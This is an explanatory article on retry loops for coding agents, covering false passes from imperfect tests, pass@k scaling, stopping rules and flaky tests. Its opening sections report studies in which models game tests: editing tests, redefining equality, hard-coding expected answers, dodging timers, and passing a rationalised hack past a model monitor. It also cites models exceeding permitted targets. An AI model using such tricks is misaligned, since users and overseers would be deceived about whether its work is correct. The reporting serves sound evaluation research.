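- redefining how the program compares values, so that a wrong result counts as equal to the expected one
- keeping a record of earlier calls, so that the same question gets a different answer the second time
- recognising the test's input and returning the answer the test expects

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14 percent of their cheating runs. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, edited the tests in more than 79 percent of theirs. Locking the test files would therefore stop most of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but much less of it by GPT-5 and o3.

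Some gaming looks reasonable to a reviewer. One task asked Claude Opus 4.1 to make a database connector use new option names in place of outdated ones, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when both were present. The model wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model used as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Across the benchmark, Claude monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench, where solutions involve more code.

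The prompt had a large effect on how often the models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1 percent of the time under a strict one, which told it to stop if the tests were flawed and not to shape the code around them. The strict prompt reduced o3's cheating rate from more than 85 percent to 33 percent. Neither the tests nor the model changed, so the difference came entirely from the prompt's effect on the prior. Performance on the original, solvable problems did not differ significantly across the four prompts tested.

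A model that passes has to use a trick, because no honest program can return both 4 and 5 for the same input. This is true even though the loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which might make some of the cheating look like an attempt to obey a muddled instruction. The stricter prompt helped much less on SWE-bench, where tasks are longer. It lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent.

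These rates don't measure how often a user will receive a gamed answer. On an impossible task, genuine answers and honest mistakes have almost no chance of passing, so nearly every answer the loop returns is gamed. On a solvable task, the loop may return a genuine answer long before the model tries a trick.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of them solvable. Each agent worked in a folder that also contained test cases and the script that ran them, so cheating was easy. The study kept some tests hidden and used language-model judges and human reviewers to identify cheating. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 0.7 percent, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 on 2.1 percent. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never hard-coded an answer but modified the test script once.

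Claude Code also submitted a heuristic solution on 20.7 percent of the problems, such as one that solves small inputs correctly but always returns 0 for large ones. Most of these failed the visible tests, so a retry loop would have rejected them. In the researchers' breakdown, 70 of Claude Code's 145 submissions passed the visible tests. Nine of those 70, or 13 percent, failed a hidden test or relied on a shortcut that does not solve the problem in general. For Codex, the figure was 2 of 114.

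The other nine problems had unfair tests. Some accepted only one of several valid answers, and others contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers for four of the nine, Claude Code for three and Gemini CLI for two. The sample is small, but the result points in the same direction as ImpossibleBench's. A verifier that rejects correct answers has a low true-accept rate. This lowers the loop's precision even if the verifier accepts no more wrong answers than before, because gamed answers make up a larger share of those that pass.

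When the verifier measures speed, agents game it in other ways. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up 235 routines that run on NVIDIA graphics processors, and their checks flagged 14.5 percent of submissions for reward hacking. Some submissions did the work on a separate thread that the timer did not cover. Others calculated the answer during the correctness check and returned the saved copy during the timed runs. A few replaced the timing function itself. The team found these tricks while running their own optimiser and added defences against them to the scoring system.

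In an earlier study published with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues also had agents speed up such routines. In 73.8 percent of optimisations, the routine ran faster by itself but did not make training a whole model any faster. That figure includes honest optimisations whose gains did not carry over to full training, which helps explain why it is so much higher than the 14.5 percent that Lin and colleagues flagged.

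### Do stronger models produce more false passes?

The studies seem to disagree about whether better models make the problem better or worse.

| Study | What it counts | Can an honest answer pass? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Any pass | No | Stronger models cheat more overall, and all models cheat more on easier tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues, SpecBench | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Yes | Stronger models have smaller gaps |
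| Gabor and colleagues | Hard-coding and test tampering | Usually | No significant trend over time |

ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when gaming the test is the only way to pass. Stronger models can do this more often because it takes skill, especially in a large codebase where the model has to find out what the test checks and how to satisfy it. Willingness also matters, so the overall trend of stronger models cheating more does not hold within every model family. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are stronger than Claude Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less.

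SpecBench mostly measures competence. A stronger model is better at building features that share data correctly, so its visible score is closer to its true performance, but even the strongest models had a gap between the two.

EvilGenie used the same problems for every model, which complicates comparisons over time. A model that can solve a problem has little need to cheat on it, so the cheating rate can fall as models improve even if their tendency to cheat on problems they can't solve has not changed. The rate did fall with ability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but Gabor and colleagues say these models may still cheat on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

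These results are compatible if a stronger model is more likely to write both genuine answers and successful exploits. On tasks within its ability, it finds a genuine answer so quickly that exploits rarely matter. On tasks that are beyond its ability or have broken tests, it is more likely to find an exploit where a weaker model would end with no passing answer.

A model can game hard tasks less often than easy ones and still have gamed answers make up more of what the loop returns, because that share depends on the ratio of gamed to genuine answers. Zhong and colleagues' finding about easier tasks is therefore compatible with the hard-task example in the previous section, where gamed answers made up a third of what the loop returned. They measured difficulty on the original, solvable version of each task, and suggest that hard tasks take more work to understand even when the model is only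 trying to cheat. Suppose a model games 2 percent of attempts on an easy task and solves it honestly in 50 percent, while on a hard task it games 1 percent and solves 0.5 percent. Leaving accidental false passes aside, gamed answers rise from about 4 percent of the answers returned on the easy task to two thirds on the hard one.

### Rates for newer models

Most of the models in these benchmarks date from 2025 or early 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises tests of Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 percent when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent, and on 37.5 percent with that instruction. All four figures are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests a small test, perhaps of only 40 runs. If so, the difference between 45 and 37.5 percent is three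 runs.

The same page reports results on impossible tasks in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Telling Claude Mythos Preview not to cheat reduced its cheating rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6 percent) than without it (24 percent), so a prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

OpenAI's results both improved and worsened during 2026. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a test on real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, in which the most common kind of misbehaviour appeared in about 0.25 percent of tasks.

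OpenAI later built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time. The later GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. But going beyond that target is only loosely related to gaming a test suite, and a result of zero doesn't rule out failures too rare for the test to catch.

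The 48 percent and 0.25 percent figures for GPT-5.6 differ by a factor of nearly 200, but they count different behaviour on different tasks. The higher figure comes from a test built to elicit gaming, and the lower one from everyday work that the model could often do honestly. A retry loop with a large budget runs longest on the tasks that are hardest for the model, so its conditions become more like those of the first test as attempts add up. Even the lower rate can matter on such tasks. If a model gamed its tests in 0.25 percent of attempts on a task where only 1 percent of attempts passed, a quarter of the answers that the loop returned would be gamed.

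## How fast does the chance of a pass grow with more attempts?

A loop with a perfect verifier solves a task if at least one attempt is correct. Coverage after k attempts, which benchmark reports usually call pass@k, is the share of tasks solved within those attempts. If a single attempt at a task is correct with probability p, at least one of k blind attempts is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Coverage is the average of this probability over all tasks.

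### Estimating coverage from a pool of attempts

Nobody knows p in advance. Researchers instead make n attempts at each task, count the c correct ones, and work out how often k attempts picked at random from that pool would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts at a task are correct. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so the estimate for k = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. It is tempting to set p to 2/10 and compute 1 − 0.8³, which gives 49 percent, but that shortcut comes out too low on average. The formula works only for k up to n, since nobody can pick 20 attempts from a pool of 10.

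On coding benchmarks, "correct" means that an attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, so published coverage figures include some false passes.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models with up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. The models were small or mid-sized even for 2024: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma, Pythia and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. The benchmarks included MATH (competition mathematics), CodeContests (programming contests) and SWE-bench Lite (300 real software issues).

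| Model | Benchmark | Coverage with few attempts | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1 attempt) | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |

On SWE-bench Lite, each attempt was a full session of exploring and editing a codebase. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43 percent of issues. Retries could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51.

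Coverage counts a task as solved even if the user cannot tell which attempt was correct. On MATH, where the researchers had no automatic checker, they chose each answer by a vote among the Llama model's attempts. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the accuracy of the vote only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c usually followed the curve

c ≈ exp(a · k^b),

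with a and b both negative. The fit was poor on MiniF2F, a set of formal proof problems. Models from the same family had curves of the same shape, shifted sideways when k was on a logarithmic scale. Moving from one level of coverage to another therefore took about the same multiple of attempts for a weak model as for a strong one.

### Why the average falls so slowly

On a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt passes, so it falls exponentially with k. At p = 0.5, ten attempts all fail about one time in a thousand. Averaged over a benchmark, though, the failure rate follows a power law, k^(−b), so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts it by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true. The researchers tested seven Pythia models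 on 128 MATH problems and found the exponential fall on each problem and the power law in the average.

This happens because tasks differ in p. Three invented benchmarks illustrate the effect. A model solves half the tasks in each with one attempt. In the "equal" benchmark, every task has p = 0.5. In the "even" one, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the "split" one, most tasks are either very easy or very hard (p follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.3).

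For the even benchmark, the average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k over p from 0 to 1, which is

1 / (k + 1).

For large k this is almost exactly 1/k, a power law with exponent 1, although the failure rate on every individual task falls exponentially.

| Attempts k | Equal: share unsolved | Even: share unsolved | Split: share unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 25% |
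| 100 | effectively 0 | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.1% | 6.3% |

After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those whose chance p of passing on a single attempt is below about 1/k. In the even benchmark, the share of such tasks is 1/k. The split benchmark has many more tasks with p near zero, so its failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−0.3), and making ten times as many attempts only halves the failure rate.

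Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general rule that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is a task's chance of passing on one attempt, the failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b) for large k. The converse also holds under mild conditions. For the Pythia models on MATH, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.19 to 0.37, so the split benchmark is closer to their results than the even one.

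The power law depends on which tasks are in the set. The researchers suggest that it may arise because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty. They also found an exception when they looked at repeated attempts to make models answer harmful requests. Llama 3 8B eventually complied with every request, so no near-impossible requests slowed the average, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. A company's backlog of coding tasks could follow either pattern.

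### Where the extra attempts go

Under the first-pass rule, the hardest tasks use up most of a large budget. The table shows average results for a loop with a perfect verifier working through 1,000 tasks from the split benchmark.

| Retry budget N | Tasks solved | Attempts used | Extra attempts per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | |
| 10 | 750 | 4,000 | 12 |
| 100 | 875 | 18,400 | 115 |
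| 1,000 | 937 | 90,100 | 1,150 |

Raising the budget from 100 to 1,000 attempts per task adds roughly 72,000 attempts, all on the 125 tasks that the smaller budget left unsolved. About half of these, 63 tasks, still never pass, and they use about 63,000 attempts, or 70 percent of all attempts made under the larger budget. With an imperfect verifier, the late passes would also include more false ones.

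### Forecasting from a few attempts

If p follows a beta distribution, a team can estimate the exponent from as few as two attempts per task. Suppose that both attempts succeed on 40.6 percent of tasks, both fail on 40.6 percent, and one succeeds on the remaining 18.8 percent. The calculation has three steps:

1. The average of p is 0.5, and the average of p² is 0.406, the share of tasks on which both attempts succeed. The variance of p is therefore 0.406 − 0.25 = 0.156.
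2. The largest variance possible with an average of 0.5 is 0.25. For a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the ratio of the actual variance to the largest possible one is 1/(α + β + 1). Here the ratio is 0.625, so α + β = 0.6.
3. The average is α/(α + β), so α = 0.3.

The failure rate should then fall as k^(−0.3), because α is the exponent. These are the results the split benchmark would give.

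Schaeffer and colleagues used a more careful version of this idea, fitting a distribution to the success counts for each task. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a straight line to the coverage curve on logarithmic scales. The line fit needed 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to be as accurate.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why the line fit does badly. Its points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and the power law may not hold yet at small k. Some of the line fit's forecasts exceeded 100 percent coverage. The researchers instead fitted a beta distribution directly to the counts, and gave each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest tasks determine the forecast.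 This method's predictions were the closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

All such forecasts depend on the assumed distribution. Suppose another benchmark has 31.25 percent impossible tasks, 31.25 percent certain successes, and 37.5 percent with p = 0.5. Two attempts per task would give exactly the same counts as in the split benchmark. But after 1,000 attempts, 31 percent of tasks would remain unsolved, compared with 6 percent in the split benchmark.

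*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that this problem is general. With n attempts per task, the counts determine coverage up to k = n, but beyond that they are usually compatible with a range of values, however many tasks there are. In Brown and colleagues' data for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the results from 16 attempts per problem were compatible with failure rates at k = 1,000 from 0.003 to 7.6 percent. The measured rate was 3.1 percent. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.08 and 3.19 percent.

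A beta forecast can also miss a single unusual task. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the forecast failure rate at k = 1,000 was 0.001 percent, but the actual rate was about 0.2 percent. Nearly all the difference came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts.

### Where the curves flatten

If some tasks have p = 0, no number of attempts can bring coverage to 100 percent. Singh and Singh analysed Brown and colleagues' data and found that the size of this group varied greatly between benchmarks.

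| Model and benchmark | Unsolved after 16 attempts | Unsolved after 1,000 | Tasks never solved in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 33.1% | 6.7% | 2 of 128 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 19.3% | 3.1% | 2 of 128 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0 of 127 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 84.2% | 71.3% | 87 of 140 |

Even 10,000 failures don't prove that p is zero. A task with p = 0.0003 would produce that many failures in a row about 5 percent of the time.

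A task can also look impossible because its verifier is faulty. Brown and colleagues found that one GSM8K problem the 70B model never solved had a wrong answer key. They also ran the correct Python solutions supplied with CodeContests, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one solution failed the tests.

Measurements on newer coding agents also show diminishing returns, though with far fewer attempts. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One attempt solved 67.0 percent of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts solved 79.0 percent. With sixteen attempts the figure was 79.2 percent, so the second eight added one task. They call tasks with p = 0 blind spots and caution that a plateau like this does not measure how many there are. A task with p = 0.01 would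 still be unsolved after 16 attempts 85 percent of the time.

*SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar slowdown with Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.1 on 300 harder repository issues. One attempt solved 58.4 issues on average. The next four added 13.1, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.4, for a total of 88, leaving 212 unsolved.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that covers coding work beyond fixing issues, gave each agent three attempts per task. Many models failed about half the tasks all three times. The share of tasks a model passed at least once was only two to three times the share it passed every time. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that passed half of them at least once in three attempts would pass fewer than 1 percent of them every time. The much smaller gap in the results is further evidence that p varies widely across tasks.

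Changing the agent does not always help with the hardest tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) ran 12 agent configurations three times on each of 239 tasks taken from developers' sessions with coding agents. After all 36 attempts, 61 tasks remained unsolved. Their reference solutions changed a median of 766 lines, compared with 368 for the tasks that some agent solved.

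Li and colleagues also examined which files the agent edited on the issues it never solved. On 93 of the 198 such issues where they could compare attempts, every attempt changed exactly the same files. This shows that blind retries on a hard issue often repeat much of the same search. It doesn't explain why the attempts failed, since the agent may have found the right file and written the wrong fix.

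## Why does a late pass deserve less trust, and how many retries are worth making?

A pass on the fourth attempt is usually more likely to be false than a pass on the first, because repeated failures suggest that the task is hard. Past some point, another attempt does more harm than good, even if it takes no extra time or money.

### The precision of one accepted attempt

Let p be the chance that a single attempt is correct. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability pβ, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)α. The precision of an accepted attempt is therefore

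pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

This is Aksu's odds rule written as a probability, and it holds if the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the attempt is correct. Suppose the tests accept every correct attempt (β = 1) and a quarter of the wrong ones (α = 0.25). If the model is right 87 percent of the time, 96 percent of its passing attempts are correct. That share falls to 37 percent if the model is right 13 percent of the time, and to 4 percent if it is right 1 percent of the time.

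The attempt number does not appear in the formula, so blind retries on one task leave precision unchanged. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a loop's success rate as the chance that the verifier accepts something, multiplied by precision. On the task with p at 13 percent, going from one attempt to ten raises the chance of an acceptance from 35 to 99 percent and the success rate from 13 to 37 percent. More attempts don't raise the success rate further.

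### What a rejection reveals about the task

People usually run a loop on a list of tasks without knowing p for any of them. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with easy and hard tasks, because the HumanEval exercises fell mostly into two clusters of difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58 percent of the tasks were easy. The model solved the easy tasks 87 percent of the time and the hard ones 13 percent of the time. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

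In a set of 1,000 such tasks, 580 easy and 420 hard, the tests reject the first attempt on 57 easy tasks and 274 hard ones. Most second attempts therefore go to hard tasks.

| Attempt | Tasks that reach it | Hard tasks among them | Correct passes | False passes | Precision on this attempt | Precision of all answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 42% | 559 | 110 | 84% | 84% |
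| 2 | 331 | 83% | 85 | 61 | 58% | 79% |
| 3 | 184 | 97% | 28 | 39 | 42% | 76% |
| 4 | 117 | 99.5% | 16 | 25 | 38% | 74% |

Precision on a given attempt falls towards 37 percent, the figure for hard tasks alone. The odds on each individual task stay the same, but hard tasks make up a growing share of those still in the loop. A user who knows only that three attempts failed should therefore assume that the task is a hard one. The precision of all answers so far falls much more slowly because it includes the many good first passes, so it doesn't show how poor the late passes are. With no cap on attempts, the loop would return 716 correct answers and 284 false ones.

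The floor at 37 percent exists only because the model treats all hard tasks as equally hard. Real tasks vary more. In the benchmark from the previous section where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attempt made after k − 1 rejections is correct with odds of 1 to k. With β = 1, precision on attempt k is then

1 / (1 + αk).

At α = 0.25, precision (the share of passing answers that are correct) is 80 percent on the first attempt, 50 percent on the fourth, 29 percent on the tenth and 4 percent on the hundredth. In the "split" benchmark, where many tasks are nearly impossible, precision also starts at 80 percent but falls to 27 percent on the fourth attempt and 11 percent on the tenth. Having many near-impossible tasks slows the growth of coverage and makes late passes untrustworthy.

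Precision does not always fall on later attempts, because a rejection can also be evidence that the tests are strict. Suppose half the tasks on a list have weak tests, which accept half of all wrong attempts, and the model's attempts at them are right 50 percent of the time. The other half have strict tests, which accept no wrong attempts, and the model's attempts are right 20 percent of the time. Precision is 74 percent on the first attempt and 99 percent on the fifth, because by then nearly all the remaining tasks have strict tests. So a late pass deserves less trust only if passes are less reliable on the tasks with many rejections. That is likely when all the tasks have tests of similar quality, and less likely when a few have unusually thorough tests.

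Some steps are also much harder than others for newer models. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each requiring a multiplication, an addition and then a remainder. Although every step had the same form, the model's error rate varied sharply with position in the chain, so a single error rate for all steps did not describe the results.

### What the experiments found

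Stroebl and colleagues also measured precision directly, on models available in 2024, from CodeGen and Vicuna 7B up to GPT-4o. They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the two exercise collections. The original tests acted as the verifier, and an answer counted as correct only if it also passed the larger set. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, at a temperature of 0.8. For each model, they compared single-attempt accuracy with precision averaged over tasks, which is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited retries on every task.

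The two were strongly correlated, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Weak models gained from retries but levelled off well below strong ones. Several levelled off below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so more retries would not close the gap.

The correlation was stronger on tasks with poor tests, which Stroebl and colleagues defined as tasks where fewer than 90 percent of passing answers were correct. Such tasks were common, making up 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in the analysis and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks.

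They speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write fragile programs that still pass the tests. That may be true, but the precision formula predicts a correlation even if it isn't. If the tests pass a quarter of each model's wrong answers (α = 0.25), a model that is right 30 percent of the time has a precision of 63 percent, and one that is right 90 percent of the time has a precision of 97 percent. Showing that weaker models' mistakes are harder to catch would require comparing α between models on the same tasks.

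The measured ceilings are also uncertain for the weakest models, because they produced no passing answers on some tasks. Cohere's small model Command Light still had many such tasks after 1,000 samples on each. The researchers bounded the effect by counting every such task first as fully correct and then as fully wrong.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to score answers to school-level word problems and returned the answer with the highest score. Accuracy rose with the number of samples at first and then fell, an early example of such a decline. This was Best-of-N, where more samples also give wrong answers more chances to get a very high score, so the hard tasks that remain are not the only cause of the fall.

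### A stopping rule

Let B be the benefit of a correct answer and C the cost of a false pass. Returning nothing counts as zero, and for now attempts are free. If an attempt passes with precision π, the returned answer is worth πB − (1 − π)C on average. This is positive when

π > C / (B + C).

So attempt k is worth making as long as its precision is above C/(B + C). For Llama 3.1 8B in the table, the rule gives these budgets:

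| Cost of a false pass | Precision needed | Attempts worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Half the benefit of a correct answer | 33% | No limit |
| Equal to the benefit | 50% | 2 |
| 4 times the benefit | 80% | 1 |
| 10 times the benefit | 91% | 0 |

If the harm from accepting a wrong answer is ten times the benefit of accepting a correct one, even a first pass is too risky, and the user should improve the tests or choose a better model before running the loop. If the harm is half the benefit, the rule never calls for stopping, but only because the chance that a pass is correct has an artificial floor of 37 percent.

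On the list where p is spread evenly, the rule reduces to something simpler. Attempt k is worth making while

k < B / (αC).

With a false-accept rate α of 0.25 and equal cost and benefit, three attempts are worth making, and the fourth breaks even. With α at 0.01, 99 are worth making. Halving the false-accept rate roughly doubles the number of worthwhile retries, so a user who wants a larger budget should improve the tests first.

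Stroebl and colleagues tested the idea on real samples, drawing 200 per HumanEval task from models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. They put the samples in 1,000 random orders and replayed the loop with every limit up to 200 attempts. A correct answer scored 1 point, no answer scored 0, and a false pass lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the penalty they set. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models. Retries added little for GPT-4o at any penalty, since it solved most tasks on the first attempt.

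The share of false passes rose steeply with the attempt number for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. One possible reason is that a weaker model produces many false passes even on its first attempt, so the share has less room to rise, but they did not test this.

Comparing one attempt at a time works because precision only falls in these examples. On the list with some strict tests, precision starts low and then rises, so a user would have to add up the value of all the attempts in the budget instead.

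The rule also changes if attempts cost money. An attempt that costs c is worth making if its chance of passing times πB − (1 − π)C is more than c. In the Llama example with C = B, the second attempt passes 44 percent of the time and a pass is worth 0.16B on average, so the attempt is worth 0.07B before its cost. If each attempt costs more than that, only the first is worth making.

Human review can make late attempts worthwhile again. Suppose a reviewer catches every false pass at a cost of r per answer. Each passing answer is then worth πB − r on average, so the precision needed is r/B. If reviewing costs a fifth of the benefit, even passes on the hard tasks in the example are worth reviewing. A team could accept first passes automatically and send later ones to a person.

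### Methods that learn when to stop

Other methods for choosing when to stop usually deal with the cost of attempts and ignore the cost of false passes. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as a box that costs c to open and holds a random reward v. Economists call this Pandora's box problem, and its known solution is a threshold τ that satisfies

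E[max(0, v − τ)] = c.

At this threshold, the average gain from opening one more box equals its cost, so the chooser stops once the best reward so far reaches τ. The distribution of rewards for a new prompt is unknown, so the algorithm estimates τ from the scores so far, errs on the high side, and tightens the estimate as more scores arrive. In tests on two collections of chat prompts, the algorithm matched the reward of Best-of-N with a fixed N while using 15 to 35 percent fewer generations.

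If a test suite reports only pass or fail and every pass is worth B, the method stops at the first pass, and an attempt is worth making if Z times B is more than c. In the Llama example, Z on a hard task is 35 percent, so the loop would keep trying as long as an attempt costs less than 0.35B, even though 63 percent of the passes are wrong. Setting the reward for a pass to πB − (1 − π)C corrects this and gives the rule above with the cost of attempts included. Both Z and π fall as rejections build up, and a drop in either can be the reason to stop.

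Giving up on one task can also free attempts for others. In *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B worked through sets of problems with a shared budget of attempts. When the procedure stayed on each problem until an answer passed, a verifier that accepted some wrong answers could increase the number of problems solved correctly, because a false pass let the procedure leave a hard problem sooner. A cap on attempts per task would also let it move on, and the user would get a failure report instead of a wrong answer.

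### Why false accepts still build up

Bhardwaj and colleagues give a formula that seems to contradict the constant precision of blind retries. If the verifier wrongly accepts with probability α on each attempt, the chance of at least one false acceptance in m attempts is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

At α = 0.25 this is 25 percent for one attempt and 94 percent for ten. The formula describes a worker that produces only wrong artefacts, so p is zero and precision is zero on every attempt. What grows with m is the chance that the loop returns something. For a worker that is sometimes right, a correct answer may arrive first and end the loop, and the chance of a false pass within m attempts is

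(1 − p)α · (1 − (1 − Z)^m) / Z,

where Z = pβ + (1 − p)α. When p is zero, Z equals α and this becomes the simpler formula. With β = 1 and α = 0.25, the two formulas give:

| Attempts allowed | Worker never right | Worker right 13% of the time | Worker right 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 58% | 45% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 94% | 62% | 3.6% |
| Precision of a pass, for any number of attempts | 0% | 37% | 96% |

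The simple formula is therefore a worst case. It is nearly exact on tasks the model can't do, which are also the tasks that use up a large budget. At 1.8 percent, the upper bound on α for the researchers' repaired checks, a worker that is always wrong has a 17 percent chance of getting a wrong answer accepted within ten attempts. At the 23.3 percent they measured with new kinds of damage, the chance is 93 percent.

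Both formulas assume that every attempt produces a new wrong artefact. If the worker submits the same wrong file ten times to a check that always gives the same verdict, the chance of a false pass stays at α. Informed retries could instead make the chance higher than the formulas predict, since a worker that sees the verdicts might learn to satisfy the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that α rises with the attempt number for this reason, but they have not measured it.

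False accepts also add up over the steps of a longer job. If each step in a chain has its own retry loop and a fraction q of accepted steps are wrong, Zhao and colleagues show that a chain of n steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 1 percent, a 50-step chain contains an error 39 percent of the time. The formula assumes that q is the same at every step, whatever came before. That may not hold in real projects, where one step's mistake becomes the next step's input.

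### Re-running a flaky test

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. The cause may be the order in which threads finish, a random input, a slow network or a leftover file. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that found 2 to 16 percent of test failures in large software projects to be flaky. A common response, according to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), is to re-run a failing test and accept the code if one re-run passes. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) reports that the software company SAP uses 500 hours of compute a day on re-runs for the main branch of its HANA database alone.

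The policy suits a careful human developer, whose changes are usually right, so that a failure is often caused by the test, but it suits a retry loop badly. Suppose a test suite passes correct code on 95 percent of runs and wrong code on 10 percent, perhaps because a timing bug doesn't always show up. The table compares code that is right 95 percent of the time, as a careful developer's might be, with code that is right 13 percent of the time, as on the hard tasks above.

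| Rule for accepting code | Correct code accepted | Wrong code accepted | Precision if 95% of code is right | Precision if 13% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a single run | 95% | 10% | 99.4% | 59% |
| Passes at least one of five runs | nearly 100% | 41% | 97.9% | 27% |
| Passes at least three of five | 99.9% | 0.9% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Passes all five | 77% | 0.001% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

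Rerunning a test suite until it passes can let through wrong code whose result varies from run to run, but not code that fails every time. The false passes this adds are therefore intermittent bugs, which are also the hardest for a person to reproduce later. A coding agent can rerun the tests without editing its code, so a retry budget that counts only edits will miss these retries.

Requiring all five runs to pass reverses the selection. The stricter rule rejects more correct code, so the loop needs about 23 percent more attempts to get a correct answer accepted, but very little wrong code passes.

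Repeating a check helps only against random errors. If a test suite has no test for empty lists, a program that crashes on them passes every time. This matters most when the verifier is a language model, because some of its errors are random and others recur on every check. Lu (2026) proves in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a majority vote over N independent checks of the same answer has an error rate of at most e^(−N/18), provided each check accepts good answers at least two thirds of the time and bad ones at most one third of the time. Sampling new answers until one passes has no such guarantee, because each new answer gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong one.

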